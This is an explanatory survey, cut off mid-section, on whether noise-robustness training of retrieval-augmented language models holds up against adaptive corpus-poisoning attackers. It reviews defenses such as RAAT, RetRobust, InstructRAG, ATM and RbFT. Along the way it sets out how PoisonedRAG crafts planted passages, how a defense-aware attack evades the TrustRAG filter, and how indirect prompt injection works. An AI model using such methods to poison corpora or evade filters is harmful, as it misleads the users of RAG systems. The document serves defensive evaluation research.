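# Whether noise-robustness training withstands adaptive corpus-poisoning attackers

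## What is corpus poisoning, and what counts as an adaptive attacker?

A language model answers questions from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date and is limited in specialist fields, and models often fill the gaps with plausible but false claims. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity all use RAG.

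When a system answers from retrieved documents, the answer depends on whoever wrote those documents. Some will be irrelevant or wrong, and a few may be planted by someone who wants the system to give a particular wrong answer, which is called corpus poisoning. One response is noise-robustness training, in which developers fine-tune the model on contexts that contain irrelevant, misleading or false passages, with the correct answer as the target, so that it learns to disregard the bad passages. It is much less clear whether that training works against an attacker who knows about it and writes documents to defeat it.

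### One question, from retrieval to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains RAG with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The system holds a corpus, such as all of Wikipedia cut into passages of a hundred words. Before any question arrives, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever passes on the K passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. K is the retrieval depth, which *PoisonedRAG* sets to 5.

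With luck, one of the five passages includes the fact that Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019. Software puts the five passages and the question into a single prompt, and the generator, a language model, outputs "Sam Altman". In symbols, the answer to question $q$ is $\hat{y} = G(q, R_K(q, C))$, where $C$ is the corpus, $R_K$ is the retriever and $G$ is the generator.

The retriever scores passages by how closely they resemble the question, and no step in this pipeline checks whether a passage is true. To discount a false passage, the generator can use only the passage's own text, the other retrieved passages, and its parametric knowledge.

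### Poisoning the corpus

Suppose an attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook". The attacker adds a text to the corpus falsely claiming that Cook has moved from Apple to OpenAI, without changing the model, the retriever or the user's question. If the corpus comes from Wikipedia, the attacker can edit pages. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. If the corpus comes from the open web, the attacker can publish a fake news item or set up a malicious website. If it contains a company's private files, an insider can add the text.

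A poisoned text must meet two conditions to work. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top K for the target question, since otherwise the generator never receives it. The generation condition is that the generator gives the attacker's answer when the text is its only context. These conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question ranks extremely well but supports no answer, and when Zou and colleagues tried this, it produced the attacker's answer on 3% of questions from one dataset. Their attack therefore uses one part of the text to secure the ranking and another to make the false claim.

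The attack has two versions. In the black-box version, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever and relies on the text's resemblance to the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses them to tune the wording so the text ranks higher. In both versions, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the generator. "White-box" here therefore refers only to the retriever, whereas elsewhere in the literature it usually implies full access to the model under attack.

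Zou and colleagues tested this on three standard question-answering datasets: Natural Questions (a corpus of 2,681,468 texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329) and MS MARCO (8,841,823). They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. They then inserted five false texts per question into the corpus, and the system retrieved five texts to answer each question. Without an attack, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS MARCO.

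With the black-box attack and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the system gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the Natural Questions items, 99% of the HotpotQA items and 91% of the MS MARCO items. The black-box figure was at least 88% across all eight generators tested. Knowing the retriever made little difference, with white-box figures of 97%, 94% and 90% for PaLM 2. A larger corpus gave little protection, as the black-box attack still reached 94% or more on a dump of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The attack is also hard to notice because its damage is narrow. The planted texts changed at most 0.4% of the answers to 1,000 other questions.

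Those generators date from around 2023. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran the black-box attack on HotpotQA with three open-weight models (a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral). They counted successes more strictly and found attack success rates of 90%, 91% and 89% without a defense. They tested no closed commercial model, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

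### What the numbers B, K and ASR measure

Nearly every experiment on corpus poisoning involves three quantities. The poison budget B is the number of passages the attacker may insert per question, and K is the number of passages the generator sees. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, B and K are both 5 and the ASR on Natural Questions is 97%.

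Although the attacker adds only five texts to a corpus of millions, those texts can make up nearly all of what the generator reads. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were the attacker's, and on HotpotQA all of them were. When the attacker injects as many texts as the retriever returns (B = K) and the retriever ranks them first, the generator usually has no honest passage to consult. To answer correctly, it has to ignore everything it has read and rely on parametric knowledge, which doesn't help with the questions that made retrieval necessary.

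It is more informative to vary the mixture. In the longer technical report, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the researchers fixed K at 5 and controlled how many of the five passages were false. For the black-box attack on Natural Questions the results were:

| False passages among the five | ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 100% |

A single false passage beside four clean ones was enough for the attack to succeed almost half the time. Retrieving more text lowers the proportion of false passages but does not remove them. With K raised to 50 and B kept at 5, about one passage in ten was false, and the black-box attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA was 41%.

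According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks of this type work only when the retrieved texts include more false texts than texts containing the correct answer. The table shows that outnumbering the correct texts helps the attacks, but "only" seems too strong. If it were true, the four clean passages would have to lack the correct answer on about half of the questions, which seems unlikely given that the system answers 70% of questions correctly on a clean corpus. However, many clean passages are on topic without containing the answer, and the experiment does not separate them from those that do.

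There is also some freedom in what counts as success. Zou and colleagues count an answer as the attacker's if the planted answer occurs anywhere in it. Their own check by hand gave similar totals, with a few instructive misses. Asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that John Williams wrote it in an alternate universe and that in our reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. The automatic count scored that as a win for the attacker. Chen and colleagues use a strict version that would not. Let $M(a, s)$ be 1 if answer $a$ occurs in response $s$ and 0 otherwise, let $y_q$ be the correct answer to question $q$, and let $y_q^*$ be the planted one. Then question $q$ counts as a success when

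$$S_q = M(y_q^*, \hat{y}) \, [1 - M(y_q, \hat{y})]$$

equals 1, and the strict ASR is the average of $S_q$ over the targeted questions. Under either count, a reply of "I don't know" is a failure for the attacker, and so is a wrong answer that the attacker did not choose. A low ASR is therefore compatible with a system that has stopped being useful.

### False evidence and injected instructions

A planted document can contain false evidence, such as a passage that reads like a news item about Tim Cook taking over OpenAI, or a command to the model to output "Tim Cook" whenever someone asks who runs OpenAI. Planting a command is called indirect prompt injection. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction. Zou and colleagues found that injected commands succeeded less often than false evidence, with an ASR of 62% on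 Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS MARCO.

Resistance to injected instructions need not bring resistance to false evidence, or vice versa. To resist instructions, a model can learn a simple policy: treat retrieved text as material to read, and never follow orders in it. The model can apply this policy without judging whether a document is true, and it loses little by doing so because legitimate encyclopedia passages seldom contain instructions it needs to follow. The policy doesn't help against false evidence. A generator that answers "Tim Cook" from a false passage about Cook's new job is using retrieved text as RAG intends. To resist, it has to judge the claim itself, since distrusting all documents would throw away the benefit of retrieval. A model that has learned to weigh conflicting claims may still follow an injected command, because a command contains no claim to weigh.

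Chen and colleagues measured this gap. One defense they tested, RAGDefender, groups retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspicious ones before the generator reads them. With this filter in place, injected instructions had an attack success rate of 3% with Llama, 1% with Qwen and 0% with Mistral. The false evidence of the black-box PoisonedRAG attack reached 93%, 96% and 87%, about the same as with no defense. RAGDefender is a filter and not a trained model, so these results prove nothing about training itself, but they show that a good score on prompt injection doesn't imply a good score on poisoning.

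### A ladder of attackers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In corpus poisoning, the goal is always to get a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the defense and how much feedback the attacker gets from it, which gives four levels of attacker.

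| Attacker | Knows | Can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | The question and the answer to plant, perhaps the retriever | Write the documents without regard to any defense | Both versions of the attack by Zou and colleagues |
| Defense-aware | Also how the defense works; for a trained model, the training method | Write documents meant to defeat that defense, without seeing its outputs | The attack by Chen and colleagues |
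| Feedback-driven, by queries | Also the defended system's answers, sometimes with probabilities | Ask, read the answer, revise the documents and repeat | RIPRAG |
| Feedback-driven, by gradients | Also the generator's weights | Compute which changes of wording push the generator towards the planted answer | Joint-GCG |

Every attacker above the static level counts as adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the adversary constructs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what an attacker can know and do. If the developers then change the defense, the attacker gets to see the new version, so every round of retraining a model calls for a new attack.

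Attacks designed with the defense in mind can do much better than static ones, even without feedback. TrustRAG, another filter, looks for clusters of near-identical passages. In tests by Chen and colleagues on HotpotQA, black-box PoisonedRAG had an ASR of only 2.33% against it, averaged over three generators. Their own attack reached 29% with the same budget of five passages, and it also had no access to the retriever, the generator or the filter's decisions. It varied the style and wording of the false passages so that they no longer clustered, and used one of the five to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. Its ASR was still far below the roughly 90% on an undefended system, so the filter helps, but much less than the static test suggested.

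As examples of the two upper rungs, Chen and colleagues cite RIPRAG, which learns from the target system's repeated responses, and Joint-GCG, which uses the target generator's gradients. An attacker can use a gradient to predict how a small change to the input would change the probability of a given output, but computing it requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so this rung is more realistic than it may sound. Neither algorithm makes an attack adaptive by itself. An attacker who tunes documents on an undefended model and then submits them to a defended one is on the bottom rung.

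The rungs rank attackers by their access, not their success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, distinguishes attackers who have the gradients, those who see output probabilities and those who see only the text. It reports that gradient methods remain unreliable on language models, because text changes in discrete steps and a small change of wording can shift the output unpredictably. It generally recommends methods that work on the text directly. An attacker on a high rung can always use the methods of a lower one, so more access is never a disadvantage. But a model that withstands a single gradient attack may still be vulnerable to someone who can only query it.

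An evaluation can be called "adaptive" and still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published image-classifier defenses that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that attacks have to be tailored to each defense by hand.

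### What it means to withstand an attack

A defended RAG system withstands poisoning, for a stated B, K, level of access and amount of search, if the strongest attack within those limits achieves only a low ASR and the system is about as accurate on clean documents as it was without the defense.

A robustness claim has to state the attacker's limits, because the same defense can have an ASR of 5% when one passage in ten is false and 90% when all the passages are false. The claim should also state how much search the attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they would not call a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day.

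"Strongest" should apply question by question. Given a set of attacks $A$ and a set of questions $Q$, the usual practice is to report the best single attack, $\max_{a \in A} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q} S_q(a)$. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends taking the best attack on each input separately, which for poisoning gives

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q} \max_{a \in A} S_q(a).$$

If three attacks each succeed on a different 30 of 100 questions, the usual figure is 30%, but the question-by-question figure, which counts a question if any attack succeeds on it, is 90%. A real attacker with one target question only needs one attack to work on that question.

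The definition includes clean accuracy because a generator can trivially lower the ASR by ignoring the documents. A generator that learned to do this in training would be nearly immune to poisoning, but retrieval would then serve no purpose. Partly for this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defenses, asks for accuracy without an attack. It also requires the threat model to assume an attacker who knows how the defense works.

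The same checklist treats the result of an adaptive attack as an upper bound on robustness. The measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, because one success on a question shows that the system can fail there, while repeated failures don't rule out a better attack. Experiments alone cannot establish an upper bound on ASR. Certified aggregation, in which the system answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results, is an attempt to prove one.

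## What do models learn from training on counterfactual and adversarial passages?

In noise-robustness training, a generator can learn several ways to answer correctly despite bad passages. It can recall the answer and ignore the documents, prefer passages that are on topic, detect traces that the developers' editing left in the false passages, or learn to answer in the short form the dataset expects. All of these raise the test score, but an attacker can get around some much more easily than others. Determining which ones a model has learned requires checking how the developers made the training passages and whether they made the test passages the same way.

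RAAT (retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training) is a useful example because it uses both counterfactual passages and what its designers call an adversary. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied it to LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. The model and the scores are now outdated, but later work still uses the method as a baseline.

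### Four contexts for every question

Fang and colleagues call a retrieved passage that contains the correct answer a golden passage, and they distinguish three kinds of bad passage. Relevant noise is on topic but lacks the answer. Irrelevant noise is a passage that the retriever found for a different question. Counterfactual noise is a golden passage in which the researchers have replaced the answer with a wrong name, date or place.

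Each training question comes with four contexts: the golden passage alone, and the golden passage together with one bad passage of each kind. For context $c_j$, question $q$ and a correct answer made up of the tokens (word pieces) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the generation loss is

$$L_j(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid q, c_j, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls.

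Ordinary fine-tuning would minimize the average loss over all the contexts. RAAT instead minimizes the loss on whichever context is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)} \Big[ \max_{j} L_j(\theta) \Big].$$

This min-max form comes from adversarial training of image classifiers, but the inner maximum here is taken over four contexts instead of a huge set of small changes to the image.

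A model that always trains on its worst context might become good at that one and neglect the others. Fang and colleagues therefore add a regularizer, which is a penalty on the squared gap between the largest and the smallest of the four losses:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}} (L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2.$$

The last component is a side task. The researchers attach a small linear classifier to the language model, and it has to predict which of the four kinds of context the model is reading. The error on this task, $L_{\text{cls}}$, goes into the total:

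$$L_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}} L_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}}.$$

The weights are $w_{\text{reg}} = 0.1$, $w_{\text{ada}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{cls}} = 1$.

### One training step

Suppose the question is who runs OpenAI, the answer is Sam Altman, and the four losses come out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Context | Loss | Typical probability per answer token |
|---|---|---|
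| Golden passage only | 0.2 | 82% |
| Golden + irrelevant | 0.3 | 74% |
| Golden + relevant | 0.8 | 45% |
| Golden + counterfactual ("Tim Cook") | 1.2 | 30% |

The largest loss is 1.2 and the smallest is 0.2, so the gap is 1.0 and $L_{\text{ada}} = 1.2 + 0.1 \times 1.0^2 = 1.3$. If the classifier's loss is 0.5, the total is $2 \times 1.3 + 0.5 = 3.1$.

The gradient shows what the update does with this. Differentiating $L_{\text{ada}}$ gives

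$$\nabla L_{\text{ada}} = \big(1 + 2 w_{\text{reg}} (L_{\max} - L_{\min})\big) \nabla L_{\max} - 2 w_{\text{reg}} (L_{\max} - L_{\min}) \nabla L_{\min},$$

which here is $1.2 \, \nabla L_{\max} - 0.2 \, \nabla L_{\min}$. The step mostly makes "Sam Altman" more probable when the Tim Cook passage is present. Taken literally, it also pushes slightly the wrong way on the clean context, since raising the smallest loss is another way to close the gap. In practice the first term probably outweighs this, because both contexts have the same correct answer. The two middle contexts affect the step only through the classifier.

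If the update lowers the counterfactual loss to 0.7, relevant noise becomes the context with the highest loss, and the next step on a similar question will train on it. Fang and colleagues logged which context was chosen in each of 9,000 updates (4,500 questions, two passes), and most were relevant or counterfactual noise.

### What the scores show

The test has 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Fang and colleagues score by exact match, the percentage of questions on which the model's output is identical to the reference answer. They also fine-tuned the same LLaMA2-7B in simpler ways. One was RetRobust, which *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) introduced to handle off-topic passages. Another was ordinary fine-tuning on all four contexts, with no worst-case selection, regularizer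 or classifier.

| Version of LLaMA2-7B | Golden passage only | Golden + counterfactual | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.80 | 38.37 | 13.43 |
| Trained on golden passages only | 74.03 | 65.40 | 8.63 |
| RetRobust | 73.80 | 68.43 | 5.37 |
| Ordinary training on all four contexts | 80.17 | 79.23 | 0.94 |
| RAAT | 83.07 | 82.10 | 0.97 |

RAAT raises exact match from 38.37 to 82.10 when the context contains a counterfactual passage. About 27 of the nearly 44 points gained come from fine-tuning on golden passages, with no false passages in training. Some of that 27-point gain is probably better reading and some is learning the answer format, because exact match gives no credit for a correct answer wrapped in a full sentence. Adding the three kinds of noise to the training data contributes about 14 points, and RAAT's adversarial components add just under 3.

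RAAT beats ordinary training on the four contexts by 2.9 points whether or not a counterfactual passage is present, and both models lose about one point when one appears. So the resistance to counterfactual passages comes from having such passages in the training data, and the min-max optimization seems to make the model slightly better at answering questions in general.

Fang and colleagues also removed the components one at a time. Without the classifier, exact match with a counterfactual passage falls from 82.10 to 81.20, a difference that could easily be chance on 3,000 questions. Without the regularizer, it rises to 82.80, while the score with irrelevant noise drops from 82.73 to 79.86. The regularizer keeps the model from neglecting the easier kinds of noise, as intended, but it doesn't help with counterfactual passages, which matter most in corpus poisoning.

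Exact match puts an upper bound on the attack success rate, because a response identical to the correct answer can't also contain the planted one. The counterfactual passages therefore succeeded on at most 17.9% of the questions, which would be a very good result if the passages resembled what an attacker would write.

### Why the test is easier than an attack

The "adversary" in RAAT only picks from four contexts that Fang and colleagues prepared before training began. No part of the method writes new passages in response to what the model has learned, so on the ladder of attackers this is a static attacker with three documents to choose from. If $D$ is the set of passages a real attacker could plant and $c_g$ is the golden context, the model's worst-case loss is $\max_{d \in D} L(\theta; q, c_g \cup \{d\}, y)$. RAAT's maximum over four contexts can't exceed this if $D$ includes the three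 bad passages. The training therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which can still be large when the bound is close to zero.

Fang and colleagues also made every false passage the same way, in both the training and test sets, by replacing the answer in one of the question's correct passages with a wrong entity. For example, if Tim Cook replaces the name in "Sam Altman, formerly president of Y Combinator, has run OpenAI since 2019", the rest of the passage still describes Altman. A model could learn to notice that the name doesn't fit its surroundings without learning to weigh conflicting evidence. An attacker who writes the text from scratch would mention Apple, which would remove the mismatch.

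There is some ambiguous evidence about what happens inside the model. Fang and colleagues plotted the model's internal state at the last input token for each kind of context. After RAAT, the counterfactual contexts lay far from the other three kinds, which sat close together. In the models trained on golden passages only or with RetRobust, the kinds were not clearly separate. The researchers regard this as a sign that the method works, and it does show that the model represents counterfactual contexts differently. The difference could reflect falsehood, the presence of two competing answers, or traces left by swapping entities. Telling these apart would require false passages made in a different way, which the test did not include.

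Finally, a correct passage is always present. The researchers kept only questions for which the retriever found at least two golden passages in its top ten, which left 1,833 of the 3,610 Natural Questions test items and similar shares of the other two datasets. In the counterfactual test, the generator reads one true passage and one false one ($B = 1$, $K = 2$), so it never faces several false passages that agree with one another. In the main *PoisonedRAG* experiment, by contrast, nearly everything the generator read was false.

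None of this makes RAAT a bad method for its stated purpose, which was robustness to ordinary retrieval errors. When training and test passages come from the same procedure, a high score shows that the model can handle new questions with familiar kinds of noise. It gives little information about unfamiliar kinds, which an attacker can choose deliberately.

### Training without false passages

Other methods differ from RAAT in their training passages and in what the model has to output. With RetRobust, Yoran and colleagues want retrieved text to help when it is relevant and do no harm when it isn't. They use no deliberately false passages. They add one passage to each training question, choosing with equal probability between the top search result, a low-ranked result and a passage that belongs to another question. The model learns to output the correct answer or, for questions that need several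 steps, the next sub-question or intermediate answer. The researchers took these steps from GPT-3's solutions after checking them for consistency. A thousand Natural Questions examples were enough to train Llama-2-13B in a few hours.

When given random passages, RetRobust did about as well as a model fine-tuned without retrieval, so it had apparently learned to ignore them and use its parametric knowledge. It still used good passages, scoring 45.7 on Natural Questions with the top Google result, compared with 34.1 for a version trained and tested without retrieval.

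RetRobust learned to use a passage if it bears on the question and ignore it otherwise. This rule is sensible for search results, but it helps a poisoner, because a poisoned passage is on topic by design and the generator should therefore use it. The rerun by Fang and colleagues fits that reading. RetRobust scored 68.43 with a counterfactual passage, only 3 points above the model trained without any noise.

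InstructRAG changes the target instead. Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, leave the retrieved documents as they are, with whatever noise the retriever happened to bring in. They show a language model the question, the documents and the correct answer, and ask it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to that answer. The resulting text, which they call a rationale, becomes the training target. The fine-tuned model sees only the question and documents, and maximizes

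$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,r)} \log p_\theta(r \mid q, D),$$

where $r$ is the rationale and $D$ is the set of retrieved documents. By default the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes the rationales and then trains on them. There is also a version without fine-tuning, which puts a few example rationales in the prompt.

With ordinary retrieval, fine-tuning on written-out rationales instead of bare answers raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.6% to 65.7%. It is less clear that the model learned to tell good documents from bad ones. In one variation, the rationale writer saw the answer but none of the documents and had to explain the answer from its own knowledge. Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure entities, dropped only from 66.2% to 64.5%. If most of the benefit came from learning to judge documents, withholding them from the writer should have lowered accuracy more.

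The training examples also contain no coordinated false passages. When the retriever has found the answer, the rationale points to the documents that support it, so the model learns to find support and report it. A well-written false passage also supports its answer, and the training target doesn't teach the model to consider whether a document that plainly answers the question might be wrong.

### Training on passages that a model fabricates

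ATM, by Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, replaces the ready-made contexts with a second language model that writes false passages. This attacker model receives the question and a retrieved document as an example, and produces a similar-looking document with misleading content. The method mixes several of these fabrications with the real documents and shuffles the order. Call the original list $D$ and the attacked list $D'$. The generator then trains on

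$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid q, D') + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big[ P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, D) \,\|\, P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, D') \big].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the correct answer, given the attacked list. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to push the generator towards the same answer probabilities with and without the fabrications. RAAT compares the size of its best and worst losses, whereas ATM compares the model's predictions token by token.

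ATM also trains the attacker model. In each round, the researchers score its fabrications by the generator's perplexity on the correct answer (the exponential of the generation loss defined above) and tune the attacker towards high-scoring passages. The attacker therefore learns to make the correct answer improbable. This is close to a poisoner's goal, but a poisoner wants one particular wrong answer, while ATM's attacker can score just as well by causing general confusion.

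The test in ATM is somewhat less tied to the training data than the one in RAAT. The generator reads ten documents, five from the retriever and five fabricated by a different model, Mixtral-8×7B. Zhu and colleagues also tested other fabricators. On Natural Questions, after two rounds of training, ATM's exact match was 54.21 with Mixtral-8×7B, 52.77 with Mixtral-8×22B and 44.12 with Llama3-70B. RetRobust, which had never trained on a fabricated passage but ran on a larger 13B model, scored 47.26, 53.49 and 49.14. ATM was 7 points ahead with the first fabricator, about level with the second and 5 points behind with the third. Its training attacker was a Mistral model, from the same company as the two Mixtral models but not Llama3-70B. This is only a hint that the match between training and test matters, because ATM beat RetRobust on TriviaQA with all three fabricators. All three wrote without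 any knowledge of the generator.

### Where the answer comes from when every passage is false

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) directly tests what a trained model does when it has no reliable passage to use, a question raised by RAAT and RetRobust. The method trains the model on two tasks together. In one, the model reads five documents and labels each as helpful, relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or incorrect. In the other, it answers the question from a list in which the researchers have replaced each document with a bad one at a probability between 0.2 and 1. To make counterfactual documents, they have Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct invent a plausible wrong answer and rewrite the real passages to support it.

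These are the exact-match scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA:

| What the model reads | Untrained | Trained with RbFT |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.5 | – |
| Five ordinary retrieved documents | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| Each document counterfactual with probability 0.4 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| Five irrelevant documents | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| Five counterfactual documents | 9.0 | 33.8 |

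The trained model does better than the untrained one on ordinary documents, so its robustness doesn't come from ignoring what it reads. When all five documents are counterfactual, it still answers about a third of the questions correctly, and those answers must come mostly from parametric knowledge. Its score is higher than the 26.5 that the untrained model gets with no documents, but that baseline had no fine-tuning, and some of the difference may again be due to answer format.

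Oddly, five false documents gave a higher score than five irrelevant ones, 33.8 to 28.2. The same happened with the other model Tu and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, at 25.1 to 21.4. One possible explanation is that on-topic text helps the model recall what it already knows, since the rewriting changes the answer but leaves many true details in place. Another is that the generator may have learned to recognize patterns in the rewriting, because it had seen thousands of counterfactual passages written by the same model, from the same prompts, as those in the test. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the advantage depends on features that an attacker has no reason to reproduce, since they can leave out the true details and use a different writer.

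Tu and colleagues also trained models on each task separately. With five counterfactual documents, a model trained to label documents and to answer only from ordinary ones scored 22.7, while a model trained only to answer from bad documents scored 30.3. Training a model to label passages as false therefore doesn't fully teach it to disregard them when answering.

### Stronger models gain less

All of these methods started out on small models. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, asked whether elaborate training is still worthwhile on better ones. They trained several models on four question-answering datasets and tested them with the top five documents from an ordinary Wikipedia search. Besides RAAT and RetRobust they included invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes differences in loss across kinds of context, and some very simple approaches, such as training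 with one document picked at random from the search results. Average exact match was as follows:

| Training context or method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training (examples in the prompt) | 2.21 | 34.78 |
| Golden document | 39.34 | 46.01 |
| Top-ranked document | 41.66 | 49.15 |
| Random retrieved document | 41.07 | 48.30 |
| Document for a different question | 39.82 | 45.87 |
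| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 |

On the older Llama 2, RAAT was about level with the version trained with a random document, and IRM was 5 points ahead of everything else. On Llama 3, RAAT came last of the seven trained versions, 4 points behind the random-document version, and IRM lost its lead. The gap between the best and worst trained versions shrank from 7.4 points on Llama 2 to 4.8 on Llama 3. With Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers compared only the golden, top-ranked, random and RetRobust versions, and the gap was at most 2.3 points on either dataset.

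In one row of the table, training Llama 3 with a document from a different question, which can't help with the answer, still raised exact match from 34.78 to 45.87. The model can't have learned to read evidence from such examples. It probably learned how to phrase an answer and tolerate a useless document, and these two skills seem to account for much of the gain from more elaborate methods on ordinary retrieval.

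Ding and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to abilities that stronger models already have. On HotpotQA, for instance, untrained Llama 3 was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones (97.5% against 91.3%), while untrained Llama 2 was more confident in its wrong answers. They conclude that developers can use simpler training as models improve.

The evidence supports them for ordinary noise, at least up to the open models of 2024. It doesn't settle the matter for poisoning, because nobody planted false passages in these tests. Among the models without robustness training that Fang and colleagues compared, size did help against a single entity swap. Exact match fell by 13.4 points for LLaMA2-7B, 8.3 for LLaMA2-70B and 5.9 for GPT-3.5. But when Chen and colleagues attacked three open-weight models in 2026 with five purpose-written false passages, the models still gave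 the planted answer about nine times in ten.

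## What happened to earlier trained defenses when attackers adapted?

Researchers have trained models to resist attacks for about a decade, and other researchers have repeatedly designed new attacks around that training. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect when a poisoner does the same to a noise-trained generator. The closest precedent is from 2017 and involved models that answered questions about a single paragraph.

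### A distractor sentence in a new place

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a phrase from the paragraph. Their attack, AddSent, adds one sentence to the end of the paragraph. Software writes the sentence by changing a few words of the question so that it asks about something else, taking a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, and joining the two into a statement. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the software produced the false statement that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar, and the attacker tries up to five versions on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

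The sentence Jia and Liang added doesn't contradict the correct answer, and it misled few people. Human F1, which scores overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100, fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when they added a randomly chosen version. The full attack lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang then tried the obvious remedy. They wrote a distractor sentence for every training paragraph (without the crowdworkers, to save money), added these paragraphs to the original data, and trained a model called BiDAF from scratch on the mixture. Its F1 scores were:

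| Test paragraphs | Trained on original data | Trained on original data plus distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| With AddSent distractors | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| With AddSentMod distractors | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training nearly solved the problem for the original attack, raising the score by 35.6 points while lowering it by 0.7 points on ordinary paragraphs. It gained only 4.9 points against AddSentMod (third row), a variant that puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses a different list of fake answers, so that the fake person is Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. Jia and Liang infer that the model had just learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training.

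The variant changes the position and the names together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each shortcut contributed. An attacker who had read a description of the training sentences could have made both changes in an afternoon without any skill, which puts this attack on the defense-aware rung of the ladder. RAAT's test, which used entity swaps in both training and testing, corresponds to the second row.

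The distractor was also easier to resist than a poisoned passage would be. It was about a different company or year, so a model that read the paragraph carefully could have answered correctly every time. A poisoned passage directly contradicts the true one, and careful reading may not be enough to choose between them.

### Detectors that caught only unsuspecting attackers

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier labels it wrongly. By 2017, developers had largely failed to make classifiers label such images correctly, and several groups tried to detect them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and, where the method allowed, on small color photographs (CIFAR-10).

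The evaluation covered three kinds of attacker. One didn't know that a detector existed, and another knew everything about it, including its parameters. The third knew how the developers had trained the detector but had neither the detector nor its exact training data.

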